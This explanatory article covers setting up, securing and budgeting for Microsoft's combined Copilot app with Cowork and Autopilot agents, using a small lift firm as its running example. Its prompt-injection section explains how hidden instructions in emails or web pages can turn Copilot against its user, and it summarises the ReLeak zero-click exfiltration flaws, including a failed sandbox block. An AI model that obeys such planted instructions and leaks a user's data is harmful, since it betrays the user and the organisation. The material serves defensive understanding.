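File permissions are a sensible place to start, because every later control works better when fewer people can open files they shouldn't. Microsoft's advice for SharePoint begins with the sharing settings, so that new files don't add to the problem during the clean-up. The administrator then makes sure that every site has an owner, removes unused sites, looks for overshared content and restricts access to it. Assigning owners comes early because an administrator can see that 200 people have access to a folder, but usually can't tell how many need it.

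According to Microsoft's guidance on Cowork, Purview runs a weekly assessment of possible oversharing by default. For the salary site, the administrator can use Restricted Access Control, a SharePoint setting that limits a site to one named group. A milder setting, Restricted Content Discovery, keeps a site out of Cowork's search, but people who already have access can still open the files directly. It is quick to apply while the owner corrects the permissions.

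The second step is to label confidential files. A sensitivity label marks a file as, say, "Confidential" and can encrypt it. Suppose the hospital gives the firm a file with the entry codes for its lift machine rooms. If that file has a label and Cowork uses it to write a Word document, a PowerPoint presentation or an email, the new item gets the same label. If Cowork uses several labelled files, the new item gets the most restrictive label. Microsoft doesn't list Excel among the formats that inherit labels, so the firm should check new workbooks by hand. Users can replace an inherited label, which lets them correct a wrong one but means that the label can't stop a determined employee.

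A label without encryption is mainly a marker, and Copilot can still read the file. If the label encrypts the file, Copilot may return the contents only if the user has the right to extract them as well as view them. Microsoft's Purview guidance implies that Cowork can use encrypted files under the same condition, but Microsoft's description of Cowork says it can't read them at all. The administrator can check which is true for the firm by testing Cowork on a harmless encrypted file.

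Labels are more useful when combined with data loss prevention, Purview's rules for what software may do with sensitive material. The specialist Albert Hoitingh describes the current rules in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), on his blog Information security and compliance. They can stop Chat and Cowork from processing files and emails with certain labels, from answering prompts that contain sensitive data, and from using such prompts in a web search. The rules are also worth testing, because in early 2026 a fault led Copilot to summarise emails that organisations had labelled confidential.

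### Deciding who gets what

The third step is to decide which people get which parts of the app. For Cowork, the main switch is usage-based billing, which it requires. Microsoft says an administrator can leave billing off but still let staff see Cowork and request access in the app. The firm then has a list of people who want Cowork and can ask what they want it for. Small firms should check the billing setting soon, because Millward reports that Microsoft planned to turn it on by default from 2 November for Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, its licence for small and midsize companies.

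Administrators can also turn off individual AI models and control which plugins people may use. PromptArmor suggests blocking plugins that can make sensitive changes in outside applications. The lift firm could reasonably start with a plugin that reads customer records and leave one that edits them for later.

A separate setting, Cowork Browsing, controls whether Cowork can use websites. Cowork browses with the employee's existing sign-ins, so it could reach a supplier's ordering portal without asking for a password. The firm could leave the setting off at first and later allow only the few sites that people need. Cowork follows an organisation's lists of permitted and blocked sites for Microsoft's Edge browser.

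Each agent needs its own identity and no more access than its job requires. A separate identity lets the administrator stop an agent without locking out the person it works for. Entra provides these identities, called Entra Agent IDs. New agents made in Copilot Studio have received one automatically since the summer, according to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*. Administrators can see what these agents may connect to, review their sign-ins and apply Conditional Access, a set of rules that can block sign-ins that look risky.

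Microsoft has also designed Entra's access packages to give agents access that ends on a set date. That would suit the hospital handover, because ending the Autopilot's goal on 5 February stops the work, but any access its account keeps could still cause trouble later.

Agent 365 holds the register of agents. Organisations registered more than 50 million in its first six months, Microsoft (2026) announced at Ignite, so keeping track of who owns them is a practical problem. According to Microsoft's instructions, someone has to submit an agent and an administrator has to approve it before users can get it through the Microsoft 365 admin center. The lift firm could refuse any agent that lacks a named owner or a next review date, as it might with applications made in Code.

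### Approvals and records

The fifth step is to require a person's approval for risky actions. Microsoft calls approval the primary safety mechanism in Cowork, which is a reason not to weaken it for convenience. For Autopilots, the administrator also has to decide where to allow auto-approval, and should leave it off for actions the service manager wants to approve himself.

Microsoft says it tested whether somebody could manipulate Cowork into emailing the wrong people, acting without approval or exceeding its permissions. Those are the right things to test, but Microsoft gives no results for them either. Approval also has a gap, because it covers what Copilot sends or changes but not most of what it reads.

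The last step is to review the records. Purview's audit log shows when someone starts a conversation with Cowork, uploads a file, runs a scheduled prompt or begins a task in the browser. It can also show which files Copilot used and their labels. If a customer complains about a figure in a proposal, the administrator can find out where it came from. For legal cases, Purview's evidence search tool, eDiscovery, can retrieve whole conversations and the files Cowork created.

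According to Microsoft's guidance from June, Cowork's activity appears in Purview's activity explorer but not in its dashboard for apps and agents. An administrator who looks only at the dashboard might conclude that nobody is using Cowork.

An hour a month is probably enough for a firm of this size to review the records. The administrator could pick five Cowork tasks at random and check whether the employee needed the files each task used. The administrator could also look for agents without an owner, uploads of files labelled confidential and scheduled prompts that belong to people who have left. The review is useful mainly if it leads to unneeded permissions being removed.

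Microsoft stores the text of staff's prompts and Copilot's answers, and administrators can search it and decide how long to keep it, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. Staff should know this, because people sometimes type things to a chatbot that they would not put in an email to their employer, such as a question about an illness. On a work account, the employer may be able to read those chats too.

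### What was still in preview after Ignite

Several controls Microsoft presented in November are not finished. Office Watch found that most of the agent controls in Entra, Intune, Purview and Agent 365 were previews, and advised administrators to try them in a test tenant. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) sorted the main announcements by status and required licence. Burgerhout (2026) found in *the Intune bits of the Book of News* that almost everything for Intune, which manages an organisation's devices, was in some kind of preview. Hoitingh wrote about Purview again in December, in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026).

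| Control | Status after Ignite | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for plugins and skills in Copilot and Cowork | Generally available | Digital Matters |
| Figures on agent use in the Microsoft 365 admin center | Generally available with certain subscriptions | Digital Matters |
| Finding agents that run on employees' computers, through Defender, Microsoft's security software | Generally available, but needs Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 | Digital Matters |
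| Entra identities for agents from other companies' platforms | Preview; due to reach all supported platforms in December | Microsoft |
| A continuously updated risk rating for each agent | Preview | Microsoft |
| Keeping computers with unapproved agents away from company data | Preview | Burgerhout |
| Separate Copilot data rules for each department or region | Preview | Hoitingh |
| Scanning files that users upload or link in a prompt | Announced, but not yet in preview | Hoitingh |
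| Agent 365 action center | Private preview due in December | Office Watch |

The risk rating combines assessments that Microsoft had already divided among its products. Microsoft (2026) said in March that Defender assesses whether somebody has taken over an agent, Entra whether its sign-ins look suspicious, and Purview whether it handles data in a risky way. Putting these in one place should save a security team time, though a firm with three agents can manage without it.

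The missing scan of uploaded files matters more to the lift firm. A rule can stop Copilot from processing a labelled file in SharePoint, but data loss prevention doesn't check the contents of files that employees attach to prompts. Hoitingh expects most of the new Purview features to enter public preview in January 2027. Until the scan arrives, the firm has to rely on telling employees what not to upload, starting with the hospital's entry codes.

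Release dates confuse specialists too. In November Hoitingh listed the department-level rules as released, but in December he described them as still in preview.

### Prompt injection

Permissions and labels keep employees from seeing too much, but they protect less against prompt injection, in which an outsider gets the AI to work against its user.

The user's request, Microsoft's instructions and any emails or web pages Copilot has found all reach the language model as text. People can easily distinguish their manager's request from a sentence in a stranger's email, but models are worse at making such distinctions. If an email contains an instruction to an AI assistant, the model may follow it as if the user had typed it.

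The sender doesn't need access to the firm's systems, because Copilot already has the user's access. The salary site is therefore a danger even if every employee is honest, because an attack that reaches the apprentice's Copilot could get at the spreadsheet that the apprentice can open.

Microsoft filters for such instructions and tests its products against them, but nobody has found a way to block them all. PromptArmor therefore advises firms to reduce the untrusted material that Cowork processes and to limit the data it can reach and the actions it can take. Reducing untrusted material is hard for a business that has to read emails from strangers to win customers. Limiting Cowork's data and actions is mostly the same work as cleaning up permissions.

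Employees can reduce the risk by making specific requests. Copilot is less likely to open a stranger's message when asked to "Summarise the three emails from the hospital about the inspection" than when asked to "Summarise everything new". Some risk remains because the user can't fully control what Copilot retrieves.

### Flaws that researchers found in Copilot

The most recent case became public on 3 December 2026, when researchers at Cato AI Labs described three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named ReLeak. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), an attacker could use any of them to steal confidential work data, including emails, chats and files, by sending one email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only to keep using Copilot as usual.

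Microsoft fixed the first flaw on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports. The last fix came two days before Home became generally available. Cato says it knows of no real attacks. Some headlines gave a different impression. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), for example, also calls ReLeak a "campaign", but the "hackers" were researchers who published after Microsoft had fixed the flaws.

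That is how disclosure should work, but one of Microsoft's documented protections, a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, failed. A customer who had read the documentation carefully could not have known. The same researchers had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and they concluded that "too little progress has been made". Security companies benefit from attention to the dangers they find, which may be a reason to discount their tone, but three new ways to get the same kind of result are good evidence for their conclusion.

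Other researchers found flaws in Copilot in 2026. In June, Underhill's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) described a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. In August, the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that could make Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

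Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, so customers don't have to install anything, but they also can't speed up the repairs. Antipov (2026) reported on 1 August, in *Минус половина бюджета за клик* ("Half the budget gone in one click"), that Microsoft had not completely fixed another Copilot flaw 144 days after learning of it. A firm that hears of such a flaw can temporarily turn off the affected feature, provided somebody knows where to find the setting.

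### Whether one app is safer

Microsoft's case for a single app is mainly about convenience. Spataro describes people as "the glue" that held separate tools together. There is also a security argument for a single app. People who work across separate tools copy customer lists from one program to another, and each program may have its own rules and records. With one app, the administrator can set a rule once and look for problems in one place.

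Data loss prevention gives this argument some support. When Microsoft extended it to Cowork, organisations' existing Copilot rules carried over, so administrators didn't have to write new ones. With a separate agent from another company, they would have had to start again, or might not have known that staff were using it.

When Cowork became generally available in June, Microsoft still listed data loss prevention for it as "coming soon", according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*, so for a time, customers had different levels of protection within the same app. Microsoft also documents Purview's support for Cowork separately because long tasks across several programs can behave differently, so the rules for the rest of Copilot may not all apply to Cowork.

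The Next Web, by contrast, warned that a single flaw can do more damage in a shared app. ReLeak fits that warning, since one email could have exposed several kinds of data. But the risk came from Copilot's access to the data, not from merging the apps. The older, separate Microsoft 365 Copilot could search the same emails and files. The merger adds the ability to act. If Copilot misreads a hostile email while answering a question, the harm may be limited to a bad or leaked answer. Once the same material passes to Cowork or an Autopilot, it could affect messages, meetings and documents.

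One app is therefore probably safer against everyday staff mistakes, which are common and which consistent rules can catch. It is riskier if Copilot itself has a flaw, which is rarer but could be much worse. In *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*, the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) similarly says that companies must decide who controls their working knowledge and who may act on it.

Reducing access helps the lift firm whichever of the two arguments it accepts. Suppose the head of sales can open 40,000 files but needs only 4,000. Removing access to the rest would cut the number of files that a flaw like ReLeak could expose through that account by 90%, whether or not anyone has discovered the flaw yet. The firm could use Copilot for ordinary work and keep payroll and the hospital's entry codes where Copilot can't search. Employees would have to look those up themselves, a small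 inconvenience since few people need them.

### Personal accounts

Private users have no administrator to do any of this. Purview and Agent 365 are tools for organisations, so a personal account has no company rules to stop an upload and no audit log. However, usually fewer people can share things with a private user by mistake.

Microsoft's promises differ as well. It says that it doesn't use an organisation's files or its staff's conversations with Copilot to train AI models. That promise belongs to the terms for work accounts, and a private user shouldn't assume that it covers a personal one. The place to check is the privacy settings of the personal account, and three questions are worth answering there:

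- May Microsoft use the conversations to train its models?
- Does Copilot remember details about the user and adapt its answers to them?
- How can the user delete past conversations and anything Copilot has remembered?

Because uploads are now stored in OneDrive, a passport scan could remain there after the user deletes the conversation. Users should also review the OneDrive files they have shared by link and remove links nobody needs.

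Web searches are a partial exception to the division between work and private use. When Copilot Chat looks something up for an employee, it sends a query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft handles these queries under the Microsoft Services Agreement, its contract with the individual user, rather than the terms for the employer's prompts and responses. An employee who asks about a confidential takeover should keep the company's name out of any question that might need the web.

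For private users of Cowork, the approval preview is the main protection against unwanted actions. It is safer to read the recipient's address as well as the text, and to avoid "don't ask again" for emails. It is also safer to give Cowork the two or three files it needs than access to a whole OneDrive that contains tax returns and medical letters.

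## Working out what it will cost

Microsoft charges for Copilot by seat and by usage. A seat has a fixed monthly price, however much it is used. Microsoft bills usage in credits of one US cent each, and the number of credits rises with the amount of work the AI does. Cowork requires a seat for access and credits for every task. Microsoft began charging for Cowork on 16 June 2026, the day of its general release, but organisations that had already used it in the Frontier program paid nothing for it until 1 July.

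A fixed price suits ordinary software because an extra hour in Word costs Microsoft almost nothing. But AI models cost real money to operate, as Niiranen (2026) points out in *Protect your wallet*, and agents increase that cost. Finding an old proposal may take one model response, while drafting forty answers takes many, plus searches and tool calls. If the seat included unlimited Cowork, Microsoft could lose money on its heaviest users.

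Usage charges also bring in more revenue from existing customers. On the earnings call after July's, Nadella said that the number of Copilot customers using credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*).

### What a seat includes

Reports from September disagree about which parts of the app cost extra. Millward wrote that Home, Code and Autopilot are all billed by usage. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) said that the seat includes Chat and Copilot in the Office programs, and that only the agents and the most advanced models cost extra. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* supports Office Watch's account. The confusion is probably because Home combines Chat, which is normally included in the seat, with Cowork, which costs credits.

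| What you use | How you pay |
|---|---|
| Chat, with Auto choosing the model | Seat |
| Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote, Outlook and Teams | Seat |
| Researcher and Analyst, two ready-made agents | Seat |
| Cowork, Code and Autopilot | Credits on top of the seat |
| Advanced models in Chat, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 | Credits on top of the seat |
| Applications running on Managed Runtime | Credits, unless the user has a Power Apps Premium licence |

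Asböck (2026), in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*, adds parts of Copilot in SharePoint to the list of extras.

Even the cheaper models in Chat can now lead to a charge. A user who picks a particular model instead of Auto may reach a limit. Until November, the user then lost access to that model. Now, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026), a banner lets the user continue with Auto, which uses no credits, or pay to keep the chosen model, provided the administrator has set up billing for it. Without that billing, only Auto remains available. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) gives mid-December as the date for the general release of this change.

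A credits icon at the top right of Chat is filled when Copilot is using credits and empty when it isn't. Typing /cost shows the details of the current session.

In November, Microsoft also began limiting how much employees without a paid seat can use Chat. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*, reports that Microsoft doesn't publish the limits, which can change during the day, and that administrators can't see or adjust them. So a firm that wants to save on seats can't calculate how much free use its staff will get.

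### Current prices

A small business can buy Copilot for up to 300 users, either as an add-on to an existing Microsoft 365 subscription or in a bundle with one. The price of an add-on seat rose from a promotional $18 to $21 in July, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Business*, a reseller's guide to the change. The bundle prices are in Collab365's *Microsoft makes Copilot bundles permanent for small business customers*. For large organisations, NPI Financial's *The new economics of Microsoft Copilot* gives a list price of $360 a year per user. Microsoft lists credit prices in its licensing guidance and its *Copilot Credits overview*.

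| Product | US list price |
|---|---|
| Copilot Business, without the Microsoft 365 subscription | $21 per user a month |
| Business Basic with Copilot | $21 per user a month until 31 December 2026 |
| Business Standard with Copilot | $23.50 per user a month |
| Business Premium with Copilot | $32 per user a month |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot for large organisations, without the subscription | $30 per user a month |
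| Credits, pay-as-you-go | $0.01 each |
| Pack of 25,000 credits, which expire monthly | $200 a month |
| Credits bought a year ahead, from 300,000 | 5–20% below pay-as-you-go |

The Business Basic offer includes a 25% discount. Without the discount, the bundle would cost $28, more than Business Standard with Copilot. A firm that takes the offer should ask what it will pay on renewal.

Business prices also depend on the contract length and how often you pay. In March, Topedia Blog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Business with Monthly Commitment* (2026) reported a surcharge of 5% for paying a yearly contract monthly and 20% for a month-to-month contract. The 20% surcharge raises a $21 price to $25.20, which is reasonable for a short trial.

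Microsoft 365 E7 is a bundle for large organisations. In March, *Microsoft AI Spotlight* put a premium bundle with Copilot and access to Agent 365 at about $99 per user a month. That description fits E7, but the figure is approximate and comes from a news digest, so a buyer would still need a quotation. The buyer should also check whether the price includes any credits, because a bundle that includes Copilot doesn't necessarily cover Cowork.

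The subscription that a Copilot seat requires costs extra unless the two are sold as a bundle. Microsoft (2025) announced new prices for its commercial subscriptions from July 2026, so an older budget may also have the wrong figure for the subscription.

### What a task costs

Microsoft prices a Cowork task by the models it uses, the material it retrieves, the tools it calls and how long it runs. A HubSite 365 summary of Microsoft's pricing gives about 100–300 credits for a light task, 400–700 for a medium one and 700 or more for a heavy one. A light task uses few sources and produces at most one result, while a heavy one combines many sources and produces several. The consultancy Redress Compliance found Microsoft examples ranging from about 70 credits to more than 1,500.

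Microsoft has also described what a person could do with 4,000 credits in a month. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, lists four sessions of meeting preparation, four of sorting an inbox, four sales reviews, two responses to requests for proposals and one customer presentation. Those 15 tasks average 267 credits each, which is in the range for light work. The lift firm's forty-question proposal would probably use more than that average, so this list would be a poor basis for a budget.

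The cost of Code and Autopilot is harder to estimate. Office Watch complained in September that Microsoft had not published how many credits a typical Code project or a day of Autopilot uses. The closest guide is for applications built in Cowork, where Microsoft estimates that a simple one uses 250–450 credits and a complex one 700–1,350 or more. Hosting an application for a department uses another 300–500 credits a month, which would be $3 to $5 for the sales manager's dashboard. Hosting thirty such applications would cost $90 to $150 a month, even if hardly anyone opened some of them.

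The service manager could estimate the cost of an Autopilot by running it for a normal week and multiplying the result. The first week may use more credits than later ones because the Autopilot has to gather information about his work.

### One person on a personal plan

Herrera reported in September that individuals would also have to pay by usage for the most autonomous functions. For example, a self-employed bookkeeper with Microsoft 365 Premium might give Cowork one medium task a week. This example assumes that her plan costs $20 a month, that she pays one cent per credit, as a business does, and that a medium task uses 550 credits.

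| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Premium plan | $20 |
| Chat, and Copilot in Word and Excel | Nothing extra |
| Four Cowork tasks, 2,200 credits | $22 |
| Total | $42 |

Running one task a week more than doubles her bill. She should replace the assumed prices with those in her account before she agrees to any usage charge. If she can do the same work one file at a time in Chat, she pays only for the plan.

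A subscriber can't work out in advance how much Chat the plan includes. When Microsoft introduced Premium in 2025, its comparison of the personal plans described Copilot's limits only as "limited", "higher" and "highest", as heise's *Microsoft 365* shows. The only way to find out whether a cheaper plan is enough is to try it for a month.

### A firm of 50 with ten heavy users

Suppose the lift firm has 50 employees and buys each of them a Copilot Business seat. Forty use only what the seat includes. Ten use Cowork heavily, and each of them runs this much in a month of 20 working days:

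- 20 light tasks at 200 credits: 4,000 credits
- 10 medium tasks at 550 credits: 5,500 credits
- 5 heavy tasks at 1,100 credits: 5,500 credits

That comes to 15,000 credits, or $150, per person for fewer than two tasks a day. These figures exclude tax, the underlying Microsoft 365 subscriptions, Code and Autopilot.

| Item | Normal month | If Cowork use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seats at $21 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
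| Cowork for ten people | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Total | $2,550 | $4,050 |
| Total over a year | $30,600 | $48,600 |

Doubling the use raises the whole bill by 59%. The bill can also rise without any additional tasks. If the ten people added enough sources to their 20 light tasks to turn each into a medium one, they would use another 70,000 credits in total, adding $700 to the bill.

Agent credits can also cost large organisations more than seats. Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculated that 6,000 enterprise seats cost $2.16 million a year. If one employee in ten used $100 of agent work a week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year.

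The firm could save $300 by buying 150,000 credits in six packs of 25,000, for $1,200 in total, instead of paying as it goes. Because unused credits expire at the end of the month, the packs save money only if the ten people use more than 120,000. Buying a year's credits at once is less attractive for a firm of this size. The discount on a plan of 1.5 million credits is only 6%, and Redress Compliance found that customers who relied on vendors' forecasts let 10–30% of their prepaid credits expire. The firm would do better to pay as it goes for three months before buying anything in advance.

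The firm could also give up seats that nobody uses. Chris Miller, whose company ATB Technologies sells Microsoft products, told Millward that 80% of a customer's users could be wasting their licences. In this firm, that would be the other 40 people. If half of those 40 never open Copilot, cancelling their seats would save $420 a month. Those 20 people would still have Chat, subject to limits that Microsoft hasn't published.

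### The change planned for 2 November

Until the autumn, firms had to set up usage-based billing themselves. In September, Microsoft announced it would turn this on by default for new purchases of Copilot Business. The change was due to start on 19 October for customers who buy directly from Microsoft and on 2 November for those who buy from a reseller, according to Microsoft's notice, copied in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026).

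Only the October change happened on time. Microsoft postponed the change for resellers to 1 December and then, after complaints from its partners, to January–March 2027. Usage-based billing should therefore still be off for a firm that buys from a reseller and has never set it up.

The rule applies to new purchases, but Heil (2026) explains in *Copilot Spending Policies* that the policy Microsoft creates covers the whole tenant, including older Copilot Business seats. If the lift firm had no policy and bought one more seat directly from Microsoft, all 51 users could start spending, each up to the default limit of 4,000 credits. The firm would pay only for what people used, but it could owe up to $2,040 for the month under a limit nobody there had chosen.

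A firm that already has a spending policy keeps it, so the simplest precaution is to create one before buying seats. Firms that don't want usage charges should also check whether the admin center allows a limit of zero. Millward reports that resellers can set the limit to zero, but Heil cites an administrator who couldn't set it below 2,000 credits per user.

### Setting budgets, quotas and alerts

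A spending policy decides who may use credits, on what and up to which amount. The lift firm could use these settings for its ten Cowork users:

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | A security group with the ten users | Nobody else can spend credits |
| Services | Cowork only | A new service needs a decision first |
| Monthly budget for the group | 180,000 credits ($1,800) | 20% more than a normal month |
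| Monthly quota per person | 20,000 credits ($200) | One person can't use up the budget |
| Alert | At 80% of the group's budget | There is time to react |

Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* gives the steps:

1. Create the security group. A policy can't name individual users directly.
2. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, open "Copilot" and then "Cost Management". If the firm has no policy yet, select "Get Started" and then "Customize setup configuration", because the default covers all users.
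3. Choose how the firm will pay. This needs a global or billing administrator, and it is worth getting right, because changing it later means deleting the policy and making a new one.
4. Set the group's budget and the quota per person. The quota is optional, but without it one enthusiastic user could spend the whole $1,800.
5. Enter the people who should receive alerts, and the threshold. They get an email when the group reaches it, and then one every week until the month ends or somebody changes the limit.
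6. Turn off the option that adds new services automatically, and activate the policy.

The option in step 6 is on by default. Niiranen found 14 services in his own list and calls it reckless to leave the option on, since Microsoft can add as many more as it likes. Microsoft's guide to credits has grown from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months, which suggests the list will get longer.

An early alert is a reason to look at the spending by person before raising the limit. In a normal month, the ten people would reach 80% of their budget, which triggers the alert, on the last working day. If their use doubled, the alert would come on the tenth working day and the money would run out on the twelfth.

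A firm that buys through a reseller has to agree on these settings with the reseller. The charges appear on the reseller's invoice, and by default the firm's administrators can't turn on usage-based billing without the reseller's permission.

### How it goes wrong

The reseller Chris Regan told Millward that most of his customers stay within what their licences include. But some people use up a monthly quota in a week, including some he would never have expected to use agents. The lift firm would also run out early if it kept the default quota of 4,000 credits. Its ten users spend 750 credits a day, so the quota would run out on the sixth working day, or on the third if their use doubled.

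When users exhaust their quotas early, the administrator gets many credit requests at the start of the month, and then the best users do nothing in Cowork for three weeks. The problem is easy to miss because the total bill looks fine. Raising the quota is right if the work is useful, but the administrator should first ask what the credits were used for.

Running out of credits can cause more trouble than a high bill. People who reach their limit lose access to the services that use credits until the first of the next month. If the service manager's credits ran out on 20 January, his Autopilot would presumably not ask about the spare parts order due on 27 January. An Autopilot that tracks a deadline needs either its own credit allowance or a person who also checks the deadline.

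Waste from forgotten background work, such as a daily briefing nobody reads or an Autopilot whose project is over, is harder to notice. The administrator can open a user's details in Cost Management and check the daily consumption. Credits spent on a Sunday, or while the user is on holiday, usually come from a scheduled task.

A person's limit can also be higher than intended. According to Heil, someone who belongs to two groups with different quotas gets the higher one. An employee who moves from a trial group with 20,000 credits to a department with 4,000 might keep the larger quota until somebody removes him from the trial group.

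Requests for credits are likely to increase after the end of January 2027. ChangePilot reports that Microsoft will then start showing Cowork, Code and Autopilot to everyone with a seat, whether or not their employer pays for these tools. Before then, the firm should decide who answers the requests and what employees need to include in them. One sentence describing the task is probably enough.

### Whether paying by use is fair

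The main argument for usage-based billing is that light users don't pay for heavy ones. If Microsoft recovered the lift firm's $1,500 of Cowork charges through the seats, all 50 seats would cost $51 instead of $21, even though only ten people ran up the charges. Usage-based billing also lets the firm try Cowork with two or three employees for a few dollars instead of buying an expensive plan for everyone.

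Usage charges tie spending only partly to the value that agents deliver, although Nadella says the link is direct. Credits measure how much work the AI does. If a long task ends in a useless document, the firm still pays for the models, searches and running time.

The argument against usage-based pricing is that the bill is hard to predict, so customers have more to monitor than they would with a fixed price. An employee who types a request into Cowork can't tell exactly how many sources it will use or how long it will run. Microsoft's categories are too broad to help much, since a heavy task could cost $7 or $15. Microsoft also sets the price of a credit, decides which services need credits and, through Auto, often chooses the model.

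Microsoft expects costs to fall as models become cheaper and Cowork gets better at choosing among them. It also says that Cowork cost 30–40% less per prompt than Anthropic's Claude Cowork in a June test. Microsoft staff ran the test with 12 prompts and used Anthropic's public rates for developers, so it is weak evidence for a firm comparing subscriptions. Even if tasks become cheaper, a firm's bill could rise if its staff run more of them. If the price of a task fell by 30% and the ten users ran twice as many tasks, the firm would pay $2,100 for Cowork instead of $1,500.

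A firm with a few heavy users still gets a better deal from usage-based billing, provided it sets a spending limit. For the lift firm, the limit would keep the bill to at most $2,850 a month, made up of $1,050 for the seats and $1,800 for Cowork. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork*, a reseller's guide, recommends starting with 5 to 15 users and a modest cap, then tracking their use for 30 days. The lift firm's ten users are within that range, and after a month it could replace the assumed 15,000 credits per person with a measured figure.

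## Judging whether it saves time

After a month, the lift firm would know what Copilot costs, but not whether it gets anything for the money. Most published figures don't help with that, because they measure seats sold or usage. If the firm paid for 50 seats and 45 employees opened Copilot every week, both figures would look excellent even if nobody finished their work any sooner.

### How many seats Microsoft has sold

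Microsoft first published the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats in January 2026, when it had 15 million among 450 million commercial subscribers. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) explains that this total excludes private Copilot subscriptions and employees who use only the free Copilot Chat.

| Date in 2026 | Paid seats | Share of 450 million | Source |
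|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 3.3% | Foley |
| By late May | Over 20 million | About 4.4% | Herrera, Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* |
| July | Over 30 million | About 6.7% | Microsoft |
| October | No new total | | Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* |

The real shares are slightly lower because the number of commercial subscribers has also grown. Still, paid seats doubled in about six months, which is fast for a product that costs extra.

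In October Microsoft talked about large customers instead. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year, and Volkswagen had announced plans to give Copilot to over 330,000 employees, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A purchase that large shows that the buyer expects a benefit, but not that it has received one, especially when its employees don't have the software yet.

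Bundles make seat figures harder to interpret. By October the E7 bundle had millions of paid seats. A company that buys it mainly for the security and management tools also gets Copilot, even for staff who never asked for it.

### Where the 4.5% figure comes from

According to a widely repeated figure, fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's business customers pay for Copilot. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes the figure to Jacob Andreou's internal memo of 2 July and describes it as previously undisclosed. Collab365's *Microsoft will fold every Copilot product into one app this August* (2026) also attributes it to the memo.

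That is probably wrong. Herrera had published the same figure on 29 May, five weeks before the memo. Digital Trends shows that it can be calculated from public numbers by dividing just over 20 million paid seats by 450 million. The Decoder is sometimes cited for the figure, but its report on the memo doesn't give it, and neither does PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps*. IDM also attributes to the memo the finding that customers disliked switching between Copilots, which Herrera's sources had described in May, so it may have combined the two stories.

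The dates are another reason to doubt the memo. Microsoft reported over 30 million seats for the quarter to 30 June, so if Andreou wrote "4.5%" two days after the quarter ended, he was using an old number.

The percentage is the share of commercial seats with a paid Copilot licence, so it measures sales, not how often people use Copilot or whether it helps them. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on the memo when PYMNTS asked. The closest Microsoft came to responding was releasing a new seat total at the end of July, which made the percentage out of date.

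In the parts of the memo that journalists quoted, Andreou wrote that Copilot had to "earn the right to exist" and should be "optimized for outcomes". The same day, Microsoft announced that it would send its own engineers into customers' departments. The Decoder saw this as a similar admission that a chatbot alone brings limited value, or at least value that is hard to measure.

### How much people use it

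On the July earnings call, Nadella said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. In October he said that daily users had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. He gave no starting point for any of these figures, so conversations per user could have gone from about two a week to four, or from about twenty to forty. Some of the growth in daily users must also come from the new seats, which gave more people access to Copilot.

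Nadella also said that customers now reach "high usage" within days, rather than months as before. By "high usage" he meant that more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month. A firm of 50 would reach that level if 41 people each asked Copilot one question a month.

This definition helps explain how a much gloomier figure can circulate at the same time. Digital Trends reports that only 20–30% of paid seats are in use in a given week, which would be 4 to 6 million people if Microsoft had 20 million seats. It attributes the range to unnamed "enterprise surveys", while IDM and Collab365 attribute it to the memo. The range's origin is too uncertain to treat it as a fact about the average customer, but it does give a firm reason to check its own use. Nadella told investors in July that average weekly engagement was on a par with Outlook and Teams, but he didn't explain what counts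 as engagement.

The 4 to 6 million figure is easy to confuse with Sensor Tower's estimate of about six million daily Copilot users in February, reported in UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*. That estimate seems to cover the consumer app, since it was compared with 440 million daily users for ChatGPT and 82 million for Google's Gemini.

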